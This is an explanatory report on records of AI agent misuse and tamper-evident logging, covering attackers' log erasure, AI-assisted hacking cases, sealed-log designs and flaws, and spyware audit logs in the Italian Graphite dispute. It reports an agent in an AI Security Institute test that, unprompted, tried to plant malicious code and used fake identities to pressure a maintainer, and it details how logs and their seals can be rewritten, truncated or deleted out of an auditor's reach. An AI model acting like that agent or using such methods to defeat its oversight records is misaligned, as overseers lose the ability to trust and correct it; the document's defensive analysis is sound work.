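The first row of the table and the 2024 figure aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that attackers erased logs half as often in 2024 as before. The first row has no MDR customers, and Sophos usually monitors those customers' networks and keeps some of their logs. In 2024, logs were missing in 39% of MDR cases and 66% of IR cases. The first row also counts logs that attackers disabled, while the 2024 figure counts only logs they cleared.

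If the 2024 figures are shares of all cases, attackers had cleared the logs in a little over a third of the cases with missing logs. Neglect was the more common explanation. Windows helps investigators tell the two apart, because clearing the main logs with the system's own tool removes the earlier events but creates a new entry recording the clearing.

Short log retention is a growing problem. Sophos found twice as many retention problems in its newest cases as in the year before, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. The median intruder in those cases had been in the network for three days before detection. By then, a firewall with a 24-hour log has no record of how the attack began. In 42% of the newest cases, Sophos could establish that the intruder had used compromised credentials but not how the intruder got them.

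These figures describe victims' logs, mostly at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. They can't show how often criminals erase the transcripts of their own AI agents. But they suggest that many intruders erase evidence when they can, so it would be surprising if those who use agents never did.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a useful comparison because it is a long-established dual-use tool that does not need AI. Criminals have used cracked copies, which work without a valid licence, for years. *The 2023 Active Adversary Report for Security Practitioners* (Shier and Gunn, 2023) ranked it first among the tools that attackers brought into victims' networks between January 2022 and June 2023, both in intrusions that lasted up to five days and in longer ones.

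Since 2023, Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, has worked with Microsoft and police forces to take down servers running cracked copies. In Sophos's newest cases the tool was "barely cracking the top 35", down from first place three years earlier. The campaign probably contributed to this fall.

It is difficult to say how much credit is due. The newer cases come mostly from MDR customers, and Sophos may have stopped some of those intruders before they installed anything like Cobalt Strike. Defenders have also had years to learn to recognize the tool on a network, which gives criminals a separate reason to abandon it. The ranking shows only which tools intruders chose, not how many intrusions took place. Use of Impacket, a free collection of network tools, rose by 83% in a year, so some criminals may have changed tools.

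The campaign also had advantages that a campaign against an open-source agent would lack. Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and can take legal action over unlicensed copies. An open-source agent has no cracked copies, because its licence lets everyone copy it. Investigators can also find and take down Cobalt Strike's team servers, because the computers under attack have to contact those servers. The campaign didn't depend on logs kept by criminals.

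### What surviving records revealed

Several investigations in 2026 succeeded because somebody still had a record of what the agents did.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work. Someone must have seen the prompts to call them vague, so at least part of a transcript must have survived. The case closely resembles one in which an attacker ran Claude and Codex from someone else's server and left the agents' transcripts there. If it is the same case, the record was on a third party's machine, and the intruder apparently didn't remove it. Fadilpašić adds that the novice "left a few gaping holes in his work".

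Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a single operator in Taiwan who built a network of 12 AI agents and used it against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, military systems and government emergency services. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, where the operator stole personal and medical data.

Acronis could follow all this because the operator had left the system's infrastructure exposed. In the record, commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator then turned to locally run models with their refusals removed, which were less capable and made more mistakes. Agents told not to bother the operator skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope.

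BOSSAI shows that using local models can still leave evidence, since the operator's own system held a great deal of it. The companies behind the commercial models may also have had records of the requests their models refused, but those records wouldn't have shown what the operator did next with a different model.

The other incidents came from laboratories that were testing agents. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins by searching the transcripts it had kept. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

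In the worst of these incidents, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute stressed that the agent did this "without specific prompting". It could establish this only because it ran the test and so had the agent's instructions. The maintainer couldn't have known from the messages alone, because an agent following orders could have sent the same ones.

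| Incident | Who held the main record | Why it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who breached 14 companies | Probably the owner of a server the intruder had taken over | The intruder apparently left it there |
| BOSSAI | The operator | The operator left the system exposed |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic kept its transcripts |
| AI Security Institute's test incidents | The institute | The institute ran the tests |

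The two criminals were careless, and the two laboratories wanted to know what their agents had done. None of these cases shows how an investigation would go if the intruder had used a local model and deleted everything afterwards.

### Why reports undercount unlogged misuse

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of cyberattacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 reports: 146 graded as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. The number of incidents grew from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. In 79 of the 2026 incidents, the AI carried out at least part of the attack by itself, compared with 13 in 2025.

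The growth is probably partly real, since the models became much more capable over the same period. But more companies were also looking for AI use and publishing what they found. The list includes a warning that its figures show "what got noticed and written up", and only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers.

Missing records can affect such a list in two ways. First, an attack may go unnoticed, or investigators may notice it without suspecting that AI was involved. Second, the grade of a listed attack depends on the evidence. A confirmed case needs a statement from someone such as the model provider, the victim or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as provider telemetry, recovered prompts or forensic detail. If investigators have only the style of the attacker's code, they can support a lower grade. An attacker who leaves no prompts behind is therefore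 less likely to appear among the 146 confirmed cases, however much of the work the AI did.

An invented example shows how much published reports could understate the share of misuse that is unlogged. Suppose that criminals misuse AI agents 2,000 times in a year and that logs exist for half of those cases. If investigators detect and report 30% of the logged cases but only 3% of the unlogged ones, they publish 300 reports of logged misuse and 30 of unlogged misuse. Unlogged cases then make up about 9% of the reports, although they are half of all cases.

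A reader who sees only the reports can't work backwards to the true share without knowing how much harder unlogged cases are to detect. If 9% of reports concern unlogged misuse, the true share could be almost anything:

| How much more often investigators detect logged cases | Unlogged share of reports | Unlogged share of all misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 9% | 9% |
| 10 times as often | 9% | 50% |
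| 100 times as often | 9% | 91% |

Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of the criminals with logs turn them off the following year, and nothing else changes. There are now 500 logged cases and 1,500 unlogged ones, which produce 150 and 45 reports. The total falls from 330 to 195, a drop of about 41%, although criminals misused agents as often as before. A government that judged its policy by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that misuse had fallen.

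The bias might be smaller than in this example, because trying to hide an attack can attract attention. A defender may notice an alert about a deleted log sooner than the attack itself. Logs also matter less when the damage is obvious. A company whose files have been encrypted for ransom knows it has been attacked, even if nobody kept the attacker's prompts. The main uncertainty is then whether the attacker used AI. Quiet data theft is more likely to go unnoticed.

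### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare rates of misuse for an agent tool with and without a logging switch. Evidence from stolen accounts shows that some thieves prefer unlogged AI, but not whether they would commit fewer crimes if they couldn't get it. They might accept the log, move to a local model, or give up. How much good mandatory logging would do depends on which of these they would choose.

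A cloud company could test whether prompt logging deters account thieves by turning the log on for a random selection of new customers who agree to take part. This would be fairer than comparing accounts already known to be stolen, with and without the log, because owners who turn it on are probably also more careful with their credentials. Researchers could then count misuse by signs that don't depend on the log, such as disputed bills and complaints from targets. If they counted it by reading the logs, they would find more misuse in the logged accounts even if logging had deterred some thieves.

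## Sealed logs that reveal tampering

A sealed log lets an overseer detect changes to earlier entries, even if someone has taken over the machine that stores it. Without sealing, investigators can usually see that an intruder has wiped a log, but they may never notice a change to a single line. Sealing can't prevent deletion, and some sealed logs offer little protection against the person who runs them.

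### A chain of three entries

Most sealed logs start from a hash chain, which OWASP's standard requires even at its lowest tier. The fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry's own text and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a cryptographic hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value such as a string of zeros.

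Suppose a tester's agent writes three log entries. The rules of engagement allow the agent to scan server B but not to copy files from it, and the tester later rewrites the second entry to hide a copied file. The table uses invented four-character fingerprints, which are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Altered text | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
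| 1 | 10:02 scan server A | 7c1e | 10:02 scan server A | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:05 copy customer file from server B | a94b | 10:05 scan server B | 5d30 |
| 3 | 10:09 end session | 02fd | 10:09 end session | e817 |

If the tester changes only the text, anyone who checks the log calculates 5d30 for the second entry but finds a94b stored beside it. If the tester also replaces a94b with 5d30, the third entry no longer matches, because 02fd came from a94b. To hide the change, the tester has to recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log.

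That is quick even for a long log, and the formula contains no secret, so the tester's resulting chain passes every check. Cutting entries from the end is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third.

The client can catch the tester if it noted the log's last fingerprint, 02fd, on the day of the test, because the altered log ends in e817. The last fingerprint depends on every entry before it, so this one string is enough to check the whole log.

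### Keys that the machine destroys

A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can calculate. An intruder without the key can't recalculate a chain of MACs. But the machine needs the key to write its log, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too.

Forward security limits what an intruder can do with a stolen key. After each period, the machine calculates the next key from the current one, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and destroys the old key. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash function H, so an intruder who steals the 50th key can work out the 51st but not the 49th. An overseer who kept the starting key somewhere else can derive all the keys and check every entry. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) developed this idea for systems in which both sides share a secret key.

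Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* combines changing keys with a hash chain. The logging machine replaces its key after every entry and uses each key to calculate a MAC of the chain's latest fingerprint, so a valid MAC on one entry also authenticates all the entries before it. The machine must also register each new log with a trusted computer and write a closing entry at the end. Otherwise an intruder could delete the whole file and pretend it never existed.

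Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who takes over the machine controls what it logs from then on. No cryptography can prevent the intruder from deleting entries, and the trusted computer can detect a deletion only when the machine next makes contact. If the machine always has a fast and reliable connection, it should simply send each entry off the machine as it is created.

Logs need a separate defence against an intruder who deletes entries from the end. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that this can go unnoticed even when the keys change, and that a single running MAC over the whole log prevents it. The intruder would need the running MAC from before the unwanted entries were added, which the machine has overwritten. But someone who saved earlier copies of the file might restore one. The paper demonstrates such a rewinding attack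 on SLiC, a log designed to survive crashes.

Newer designs are faster but still rely on another machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a system that keeps the running MAC in memory and saves it occasionally. The design assumes that the logs go to a separate, trusted machine from time to time.

Forward security works against someone who gains access after logging begins, such as an intruder or an agent that a malicious web page has hijacked, but it does much less against the operator, who has access from the start. A dishonest tester can copy the first key before the machine destroys it and use the copy to rewrite the log later. The client has no way to check that the tester's laptop destroyed the key.

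Shared keys also create a risk for the tester. A client who holds the starting key can forge entries as easily as check them, so the log would be poor evidence in a dispute between client and tester. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the client needs only the public key to check entries.

### Sealing in the Linux system journal

The logging service journald, which many Linux distributions install by default, has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012. An administrator creates the keys and stores the verification key on another machine. By default, journald then changes its sealing key every 15 minutes. Some systems now turn sealing on automatically. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a platform of separate virtual machines that seals each machine's journal whenever logging is on.

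If an intruder takes over at 8:35, the seals protect the log entries up to 8:30. The key for 8:30 to 8:45 is still on the machine, so the intruder can rewrite the last five minutes of entries. An attack as fast as the one in which an intruder gained an administrator's keys to an AWS account in eight minutes could fit entirely between two seals on a Linux machine.

For years the journal's protection was much weaker than this. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, by Dörre and Ottenhues, describes three ways to alter what an administrator sees without the verification tool detecting it, all of which had been possible since 2012.

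The worst flaw let an intruder forge old entries even though forward security had worked and the old keys were gone. The tool rejected entries that were too new for the key that sealed them, but not entries that were too old. An intruder who broke in at 8:35 could therefore rewrite the entries from 8:05, seal them with the current key, and pass verification.

Intruders could also cut entries from the end of the log. When nothing happened for 15 minutes, journald wrote no seal, so the tool couldn't distinguish a quiet period from a deleted one. Dörre and Ottenhues recommended sealing empty periods too. The remaining weakness was that the seals cover the journal's entries but not the index administrators use to filter them. An intruder could therefore hide some entries from a search for one program's messages, though they stayed in the full log.

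Dörre and Ottenhues reported the problems in January 2023. The journal's developers accepted fixes for forged and missing entries that autumn and released them in version 255 in December. The fix for missing entries is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues proposed. If journald stopped and restarted during the last full period before a break-in, the intruder can still remove what it logged after the restart. The public vulnerability records remained marked "disputed", and Dörre and Ottenhues received no explanation.

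The fix for forged entries changes only the verification tool, so an overseer should be able to check older journals with a current copy of the tool. But sealing covers only what programs write to the journal, so it doesn't protect Claude Code's transcript, which is an ordinary file elsewhere on the disk.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Hash chains are poorly suited to proving that a single entry is genuine. To verify the fifth entry in a log of a million, the client would have to recalculate the chain to the end, so the tester would have to hand over every later entry. This is slow and reveals almost the whole log.

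A Merkle tree solves both problems. In a log of four entries with fingerprints a, b, c and d, the logging program hashes the fingerprints in pairs to get H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d), then hashes those two results together to get a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log without showing the client the other three, the tester supplies that entry's text along with d and H(a ‖ b). The client calculates c from the text, hashes it with d, hashes H(a ‖ b) with the result, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

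A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n fingerprints, so doubling the log adds only one. For a million entries, that is about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a related tree for logs kept by an untrusted party. The keeper has to prove to auditors that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before, but the proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. In their benchmarks, the system handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second, so computing load is not a good reason to skip audits.

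A witness outside the operator's control has to store the log's latest fingerprint or root at regular intervals so that the log can later be compared with its past. The witness doesn't need to see any entries.

The interval between these messages limits how much the operator can hide. Suppose the witness receives fingerprints at 12:00 and 12:10, and the agent copies a forbidden file at 12:07. Before 12:10, the operator can cut or rewrite anything logged since 12:00, then send a fingerprint of the altered log. But once the operator has sent an honest fingerprint, it can't hide the copying, because a log without that record would not match. With a 10-minute interval, the operator can remove at most the last 10 minutes of the log without being caught.

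This limit holds only if the operator keeps to the schedule. An operator who skips the 12:10 message has until the next one to alter recent entries, so the witness should raise an alarm when a message is late.

Operators can also witness one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that exchange their latest fingerprints and record the ones they receive in their own logs. An attacker could then rewrite one log unnoticed only by altering the other machines' logs too.

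### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds these techniques into a logger for AI agents. Each entry records the action the model proposed, any policy checks and human approval, the command that ran, and its effects. It also identifies the agent's sources, its software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because of privacy and contractual limits.

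The recorder chains the entries together and gathers them into batches, usually of 100. It builds a Merkle tree for each batch and combines the tree's root with the result for the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It sends only this 32-byte combined value to the witness, which here is a public blockchain. Many independent computers maintain this ledger, and no single party can easily rewrite it.

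Smaller batches give the operator less time to tamper but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed for 100 publications on a test network and estimated the price of publishing a log of 100,000 events, which is about 28 hours of work at one event a second.

| Events per batch | Time between publications | Cost on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a cheaper secondary network |
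|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Fees change, so these figures are only a guide, but on the secondary network the cost is trivial even for small batches. The recorder is also fast. It took about 48 microseconds to log a typical event, compared with 20 for a plain log. Each event used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign the publication, but that is still much shorter than most agent actions.

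To test the seal, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. In a "fork", they recorded a second, internally consistent version of the log.

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees too | With publication too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
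| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected edits at nine of the ten positions tested and missed only the last event, which has no successor to reveal the change, so the 90% isn't a general detection rate. The edits also seem to have left the later fingerprints unchanged, since an attacker who recalculated them would have defeated the bare chain at every position. A dishonest operator would write a new, consistent history, as in the fork test, where only the published value revealed the change.

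These results confirm that the software behaves as the mathematics predicts. They provide little evidence about real disputes, since the events were mostly synthetic and the experimenters designed the attacks themselves. The experimenters also didn't compare the blockchain with simpler witnesses. They argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when the two sides never agreed on anyone to trust, and that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when the two sides did. A tester and a client have a contract, so the client can act as the witness and receive the fingerprints by email.

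### Records lost under load

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The log is kept where the agent has no permission to write, though a log can still lose entries without any tampering. In Jing's benchmark, attempts to sneak a dangerous command past the controls succeeded 98.3% of the time without the system and 7.7% with it. Much of the improvement came from the operating system's sandbox. The system also blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks.

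When actions came one at a time, the log recorded every decision and its outcome. When several processes wrote to it at once, entries vanished without any warning:

| Processes writing at once | Records lost originally | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix made each process wait for its turn and confirm that its entry had reached the disk. No entries were lost in five repetitions of each test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing also found that the program reading the log silently skipped damaged lines, so an auditor would need a separate check to know that anything was missing.

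Sealing would not have exposed these losses, because an entry that never reaches the log is not part of the chain. An overseer who finds a third of the records missing might well suspect the operator, even though the cause was eight processes writing to one file. Agent Flight Recorder passes all entries through a single writer, which should prevent this kind of loss. A program could also number each action before running it, so a lost entry would leave a gap in the numbers.

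The sandbox in Jing's study blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace on the same drive but allowed one on a different drive, where a decoy file was deleted with no sign of an error. An agent could presumably delete a log on another drive in the same way. This is a problem because the system depends on keeping the log out of the agent's reach.

### Halo-record and the search for a witness

Halo-record is a free logging package for AI agents by Brian Kuan, who previously worked at the compliance company Vanta. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the package adds an entry to a hash chain for each tool call, model call, use of data and approval, and anyone can check the chain without a key or an account. Kuan hopes that software vendors will give these logs to customers who want to know what an agent did with their data.

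At the launch, a reader on the forum Hacker News asked why someone who holds the chain couldn't edit and "re-seal" it. The owner can do this, and Kuan's answer is to use an outside witness. According to the package's documentation, *halo-record*, the witness receives only the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Kuan, posting as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, added that customers would notice if a vendor stopped sending these checkpoints.

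It is not yet settled who will run the witness. A vendor could run its own, but that would prove nothing to a customer. Another reader pointed out that no well-known organisation offers the service, and Kuan agreed that one is needed. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness. If vendors pay for it, the witness will depend on the companies it is meant to check, much as auditors do. Sending the same fingerprints to two unrelated witnesses would reduce this risk, and the fingerprints are so short that this would add almost no overhead.

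Vendors have shown little sign of wanting sealed logs yet. Kuan told Help Net Security that the users so far were "mostly engineers and security researchers kicking the tires". He expects pressure from insurers and from AIUC-1, a standard that he says requires tamper-evident logs.

Kuan also cites a July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days and investigators recovered only some of its logs. He uses the case to show why agents need better records, but an attacker's agent wouldn't have run Halo-record.

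### Actions that nobody wrote down

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if it has an entry for everything the agent did. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and its logging program records 940. The witness stores the number 940 and the matching fingerprint, and every later check succeeds, even though the 60 missing actions might include the only one that broke the rules.

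*halo-record* overstates what a witness can do. It presents the stored count and fingerprint as the way to prove completeness, and its command for comparing the log with the witness's copy returns a "completeness verdict". The comparison shows whether records that existed at the last checkpoint have since disappeared, but not whether the vendor recorded everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful, stating that their recorder does not aim to provide completeness.

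Telling the agent to log everything is unlikely to close the gap. When Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, they still let 78.1% of the dangerous actions through, and an instruction to keep a log would probably be no more reliable.

A better remedy is to record the agent's actions at a gateway, a separate program that every action has to pass through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check permission each time an agent calls a tool, rather than once at the start. That check is also a good time to record the call. If the gateway holds the passwords and the agent has no other network connection, the agent can't reach a server without leaving an entry in the log.

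A gateway's position determines which actions it can record. In the usual loop, the model requests each action and receives the result, so both pass through a proxy between the agent and its model. The proxy would miss anything the surrounding program did without reporting it to the model. brian_kuan's objection that such a proxy misses file writes and database reads, because they happen in the agent's own code, is therefore only partly right. A gateway between the agent and its tools would catch more of the unreported actions, but not those inside the agent's own process.

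Whoever runs the gateway can still switch it off. If the tester runs it, the client has to trust that all the traffic went through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a protected part of the processor that can prove to outsiders what software it runs. They haven't built this, and it would still fail if someone stole the processor's signing key or found a way round the gateway. The client could more simply run the gateway itself, at least in a test of its own network.

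Another developer in the Hacker News thread suggested that vendors commit in advance to what they will deliver, as scientists do when they register an experiment before running it. A tester could commit to a list of steps, and any step missing from the log would be easy to spot. As brian_kuan replied, this can't reveal an action that was never on the list, which is what security teams fear most. The target's logs or the provider log might reveal such an action.

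### Keeping the content private

A witness needs only fingerprints, so an operator can prove that a log is unaltered without publishing any of it. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the full content of each event, which it stores separately from the chain. An auditor can then confirm that a record was in the log at a certain time without learning what the agent did. If the auditor needs the content, the operator hands over the key for that event, and the auditor decrypts the content and checks that it matches the fingerprint.

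Each event has its own key, so the operator can open three events out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. A master secret generates a key for each batch, and the batch key generates the keys for its events. An auditor who gets a batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch. The operator decides which events to open, whereas an escrowed log would give others a say in that decision.

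Outsiders can guess a one-word entry such as "approved" or "denied" from its fingerprint, just as they can guess a short password. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this. If the recorder publishes after every 100 events, outsiders can also tell when the agent is busy, which could warn a firm's defenders that a hidden test has begun. Publishing at fixed times avoids this.

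If the operator deletes the content, the surviving fingerprints still prove that a record existed and when it was logged. But the overseer can't find out what the record said unless the client or the provider kept a copy to check against the fingerprints.

Destroying the encryption key has the same effect as deleting the content, but only if the key can't be regenerated. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an event's key is pointless while the batch key exists, because the event's key can be regenerated from it. By the same reasoning, the batch key can be regenerated from the master secret, so the operator would also have to re-encrypt everything worth keeping and then replace the master secret.

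An overseer can't tell from a missing record whether the operator was protecting a client's secrets or hiding a mistake. The operator can help by adding an entry for each deletion, recording the date, the reason and the name of the person who ordered it. If the contract sets a deletion date, the overseer can also check whether the operator deleted the content on schedule or the day after a complaint.

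## Customer-held records in commercial spyware

Several companies sell governments spyware, software that secretly copies messages and other data from a person's phone. Vendors and customers say that abuse would appear in a customer-held log, a record that is stored on infrastructure the customer controls and that others may be allowed to check. A dispute that began in Italy in 2025 tested this safeguard.

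### Who sells spyware and who buys it

Three of the best-known spyware products are Pegasus from NSO Group, Graphite from Paragon Solutions, and Predator from Intellexa. NSO and Paragon are Israeli companies, and Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, is a former commander in Israeli military intelligence. NSO says it sells only to government intelligence agencies and law enforcement (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*).

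Spyware is dual-use because a government that buys it to catch terrorists can also use it against its critics. Rijtano interviewed Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish politician who was running a campaign against the ruling party when Pegasus infected his phone. Brejza says the people behind the surveillance got 85,000 of his messages and that national television broadcast altered versions of them. A sealed copy of the originals could have exposed the changes, but only if Brejza or a court had access to it.

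An intelligence agency doesn't want a foreign company to know whom it is watching. In a disclaimer quoted by The Wire, NSO says it does "not have visibility into the specific operational uses" of its products unless the customer grants access. This arrangement also suits the vendor, because it is harder to blame a company for abuses it couldn't see.

### NSO's "tamper proof" records

NSO says its customers' systems keep a record. According to The Wire, when NSO investigates suspected misuse, its contracts require the customer to provide information that the system maintains in a "tamper proof manner". NSO therefore depends on the customer's cooperation to get this information, and only after misuse is suspected. The phrase "tamper proof" does not specify what each entry contains or what stops the people who run the server from changing it. An outsider could test the claim if someone other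 than the customer held fingerprints of earlier versions of the log.

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, first published in 2021, sets out what the company can do about misuse, up to ending a customer's access. NSO has said it did this several times, according to OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*. For 2024, it reported three investigations, after which it cut ties with one customer and imposed "alternative remediation measures" on another. It didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't check its account. The edition for 2025 has even less detail, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*.

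These documents also have a lobbying purpose. In January 2024, while NSO Group was trying to get off a US trade blacklist, a lawyer for the company took its *2023 Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2024) to a meeting with a contact at the US House of Representatives.

Some of NSO's statements fit poorly with its claim to see so little. In 2021 it told reporters it could "confirm" that nobody had used its technology against a particular man or the relatives the reporters had asked about. To know this, NSO must have checked customers' records or taken the customers' word for it. According to The Record, a filing in WhatsApp's lawsuit over Pegasus quotes an NSO executive as saying that installation through WhatsApp was "not a matter for customers to operate". WhatsApp picked the quotation to help its case, and it doesn't show that NSO knew who the targets were. But if NSO's systems handled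 the installation, NSO could have kept its own record.

### What the Italian committee found in Graphite's logs

On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned the users of seven Italian phone numbers that spyware might have infected their devices. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage. Press reports soon named other possible targets, including Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of the migrant-rescue group Mediterranea Saving Humans.

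COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, investigated their use of the Graphite spyware and published its findings in June 2025 as *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione*. The committee can visit the agencies' offices after notifying the prime minister, but it doesn't have the powers of a parliamentary commission of inquiry. The foreign intelligence agency, AISE, and the domestic one, AISI, had both bought Graphite under contracts that barred its use against journalists and human rights activists.

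According to COPASIR, an officer has to log in to Graphite with a username and password, and every use leaves a trace in two records.

| | Database | Audit register |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Information collected from the target | Operations and every access to the system, including any by Paragon for maintenance |
| Location | Customer's premises | Servers at the customer |
| Can the customer delete entries? | Yes | No |

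Later in the same document, the committee writes that modern interception tools store data in databases that public bodies can't erase without the vendor's help. This conflicts with its description of Graphite's database, unless the committee meant other products. Such databases worried the committee because Italian law requires the agencies to destroy intercepted material. That duty is easier to reconcile with a permanent register of operations than with permanent storage of private messages.

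On 7 May 2025, committee members visited both agencies and searched the database and the register for Cancellato's number, which they had obtained independently. They found no sign that either agency had used Graphite against him. They also found no request to monitor him in the files of the intelligence coordinating department, DIS, or of the Rome prosecutor general, who authorises live interceptions. The prosecutor's files are a useful second source because the agencies don't hold them. But an officer who used Graphite without permission wouldn't have filed a request.

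Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) argues that the search proves little about the register. Even if the software gives the customer no way to edit entries, someone with enough access to the server might still be able to change them, and the visits took place more than three months after the first press reports. Osservatorio Nessuno wants an independent forensic examination. The objection seems right, because the committee describes searching the logs but not testing whether anyone had altered them. A search can miss entries that an intruder has hidden, as can happen in the Linux journal.

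The committee confirmed that the agencies had monitored Casarini and Caccia, and found the surveillance lawful. It accepted that the contracts' ban on targeting activists didn't apply, because the agencies were interested in the two men's possible links to irregular immigration and not in their activism. Even a perfect log couldn't show whether the ban applied, because the same entry is a breach or a permitted use depending on how the customer describes the target. The committee also gives a puzzling pair of dates, writing that the operation ended in May 2024 but that the government authorised the use of Graphite in it on 5 September 2024.

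### The dispute over Cancellato's phone

Paragon disputed the Italian authorities' handling of the case within days. Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening* reports that Paragon had offered the government and Parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that the company said it ended its Italian contracts because they declined. COPASIR had given a different account, in which Paragon and the agencies agreed on 14 February to suspend Graphite for new targets and the contract ended later.

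Intelligence sources confirmed that they had turned down an inspection of the logs. They said it would have exposed confidential data, according to *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy over government’s refusal to investigate*. Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing* reports that COPASIR responded to Paragon by declassifying the transcript of the company's closed hearing in April.

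A log of everyone the agencies monitored would be extremely sensitive, and they had good reason to withhold it from a foreign company, so their refusal doesn't show that they had something to hide. Paragon wasn't a neutral inspector, since it wanted to protect its reputation for selling only to responsible customers. An expert with security clearance and no stake in the result could have examined the log without giving Paragon access to it.

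Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines phones for spyware, gave a third account. In April 2025 they told the committee that they had confirmed infections on Casarini's and Caccia's phones but not on Cancellato's, which they were still analysing. In May they called Cancellato a confirmed Paragon target, citing the warning from WhatsApp's owner, Meta. The committee replied that Meta couldn't be certain whom the spyware had affected. In June, Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* identified a second target at Fanpage. It also cautioned that traces of an infection "may have been overwritten", so finding none doesn't prove that a phone wasn't hacked.

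### What has happened since

In March 2026 prosecutors in Rome and Naples received a forensic report on seven people's phones. Italy's Postal Police and a panel of university professors had examined the phones, according to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026). Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) reports that prosecutors confirmed Cancellato had been hacked. They found no link to AISI, and the search for the culprits continued, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’*.

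Blueprint for Free Speech calls the committee's investigation "clearly flawed". The committee was too quick to treat the lack of forensic proof as support for its conclusion. But its main finding, that the Italian agencies hadn't used Graphite on Cancellato, could still be true. Paragon had customers in many countries, and the committee noted that Paragon's terms didn't stop foreign customers from targeting Italian numbers. The Italian logs could be accurate and complete while the relevant entry is on another government's server, which an Italian committee can't search.

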